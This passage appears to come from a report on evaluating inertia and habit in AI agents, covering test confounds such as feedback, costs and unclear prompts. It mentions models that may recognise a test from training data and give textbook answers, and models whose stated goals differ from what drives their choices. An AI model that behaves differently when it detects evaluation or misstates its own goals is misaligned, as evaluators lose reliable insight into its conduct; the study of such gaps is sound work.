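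Long use may also fail to produce a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which extensive training failed to make people's behaviour more habitual. So even if the copies with 24 months of use respond like those with three months, the agent could still form habits under other conditions.

Feedback changes what the test measures. If forecasts visibly worsen or costs rise during the test, the agent may drop the feed because of those results without revising its valuation. Hiding all results prevents this, but then an agent that relies on its error tally has nothing to trigger a re-evaluation. The evaluator should run the test both with results shown and with results hidden.

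If the prompt states that replanning costs $512 but the agent loses nothing by replanning, the stated cost may have no effect, because the agent has no reason to widen its inaction band. The charge should come out of a budget that the agent needs for its forecasts.

The agent may also recognise the test. Barkett and colleagues kept much of a famous experiment, including its dates of 1967 and 1972, so a model that had read about it could have given the textbook answer. Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini had trained on the published data from their fishing game. Invented histories can also reveal the test. Claude Fable 5's safety layer blocked them, so Xiao and Yu could not run their sunk-cost test on that model. A safer test lets the agent build up its own history and hides the change among ordinary variations in the feed.

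Unclear instructions can make an agent appear inert. Some of Menon and colleagues' models kept old shares because the prompt did not make clear that the budget included existing holdings. Once this was clear, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently. An evaluator should check that the agent knows it may cancel the feed before treating a renewal as evidence of an inaction band.

Finally, what an agent writes may differ from what drives its choices. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, the goals that models stated at the end largely matched their behaviour, but Menon and colleagues' models often named the right goal and failed to act on it. Even the largest models in *Utility Engineering* chose the option with their highest measured utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time when they could answer freely. Frequent forecasting can also mislead, since Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly ran forecasts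 in the finance simulation and hardly ever acted on them.
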